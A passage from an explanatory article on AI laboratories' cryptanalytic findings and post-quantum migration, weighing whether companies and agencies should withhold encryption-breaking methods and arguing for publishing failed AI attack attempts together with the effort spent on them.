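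Certificates are further behind than encrypted traffic in the move to post-quantum cryptography. A certificate lets a browser confirm that a bank's website is genuine. The post-quantum versions add about 15 kilobytes to each connection, which slows it down, so Cloudflare plans to use a more compact design. Such engineering takes time, however urgent the warning is.

British officials used the discovery to press organisations to meet their existing deadlines. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said at a briefing on 3 December that the deadlines "must, should be hit now" because of the discovery, WSVN reports. Both countries want the upgrade finished by the start of 2031. It will take months or years to learn whether his words made slow defenders, such as hospitals, move faster.

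### Why the companies and agencies withheld the details

Premise 3, that secrecy harms defenders more than attackers, depends heavily on what the undisclosed discoveries are. The published lattice attack was safe to release because no existing machine could run it, and neither could a quantum computer of any realistic size. A faster way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers would be dangerous to release, because anyone with enough rented computing power could use it that day, while defenders would need months or years to replace RSA. If the companies found something like that, withholding the method protects defenders, and premise 3 is false for secrecy about the method.

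If using the discovery requires a quantum computer, the case for secrecy is weaker, since attackers would have to wait for the machine. But there is still some reason for secrecy, because adversaries who learn that the encryption will be easier to break than they thought have a reason to store more traffic now.

The agencies' main explanation is that they want time to put upgrades in place before the capability spreads. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also spoke of "buying time for our systems to become more secure" in CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, though he was referring to the advance and spread of AI in general. Prince similarly said that some time remained before any techniques came out.

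A delay only helps organisations that use it to upgrade. As with the 6-month and 48-month defences compared earlier, a year's delay can protect a bank that upgrades quickly, but a utility that needs four years will still be exposed for most of that time. The companies also have to prevent theft of the method in the meantime, a risk CBS News raised about any encryption-breaking algorithms the laboratories discover.

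### Criticism of the disclosures

Most of the criticism concerned how the companies communicated, and some of it was deserved. Cybernews reports that experts blamed Anthropic's initial silence for helping to spread panic. The company had good reason to let cryptographers examine the work before publishing, since a false claim about encryption would also have caused alarm. But during those two weeks it could have announced that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that it knew of no practical attack, and that RSA wasn't involved. An attacker would have learned almost nothing useful from this. Kobeissi posted some of this information himself, but one cryptographer's post carried less weight than a company statement would have.

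That remedy would not have worked as well for the December warning. If a company routinely denies that it has broken RSA, people will treat any later silence as an admission. The company would have to either give a vague answer every time, even when it has nothing to hide, or accept that the lack of a denial will eventually reveal a secret. The physicists who stopped publishing on fission had the same problem.

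The review group urged AI laboratories to work with outside cryptographers and to share which systems they had failed to break, what methods they had tried, and how much effort they had put in. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, a member of the group, thought the unstructured designs looked more secure because Anthropic's work had not produced an improved attack on them.

A failed attack is useful because it lowers the estimated chance that a successful one exists. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a serious weakness, and that a laboratory's model would find such a weakness 60% of the time. If the model tries and finds nothing, the chance of a serious weakness falls to about 4%. This result can help someone choose between two schemes. It gives attackers no method, although it may save them from repeating the same attempts.

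The calculation works only if outsiders know how hard the model tried, so the group asked for the effort as well as the outcome. An afternoon's attempt might find a real weakness 5% of the time, and its failure would lower the estimated chance that one exists only from 10% to about 9.5%. The laboratories could publish such reports for the newer schemes, where nobody is hiding a success, without revealing whether they had broken RSA. Publishing them for RSA and elliptic curves would now be harder, because a laboratory that described its failures against one and stayed silent about the other would show others which one to attack.
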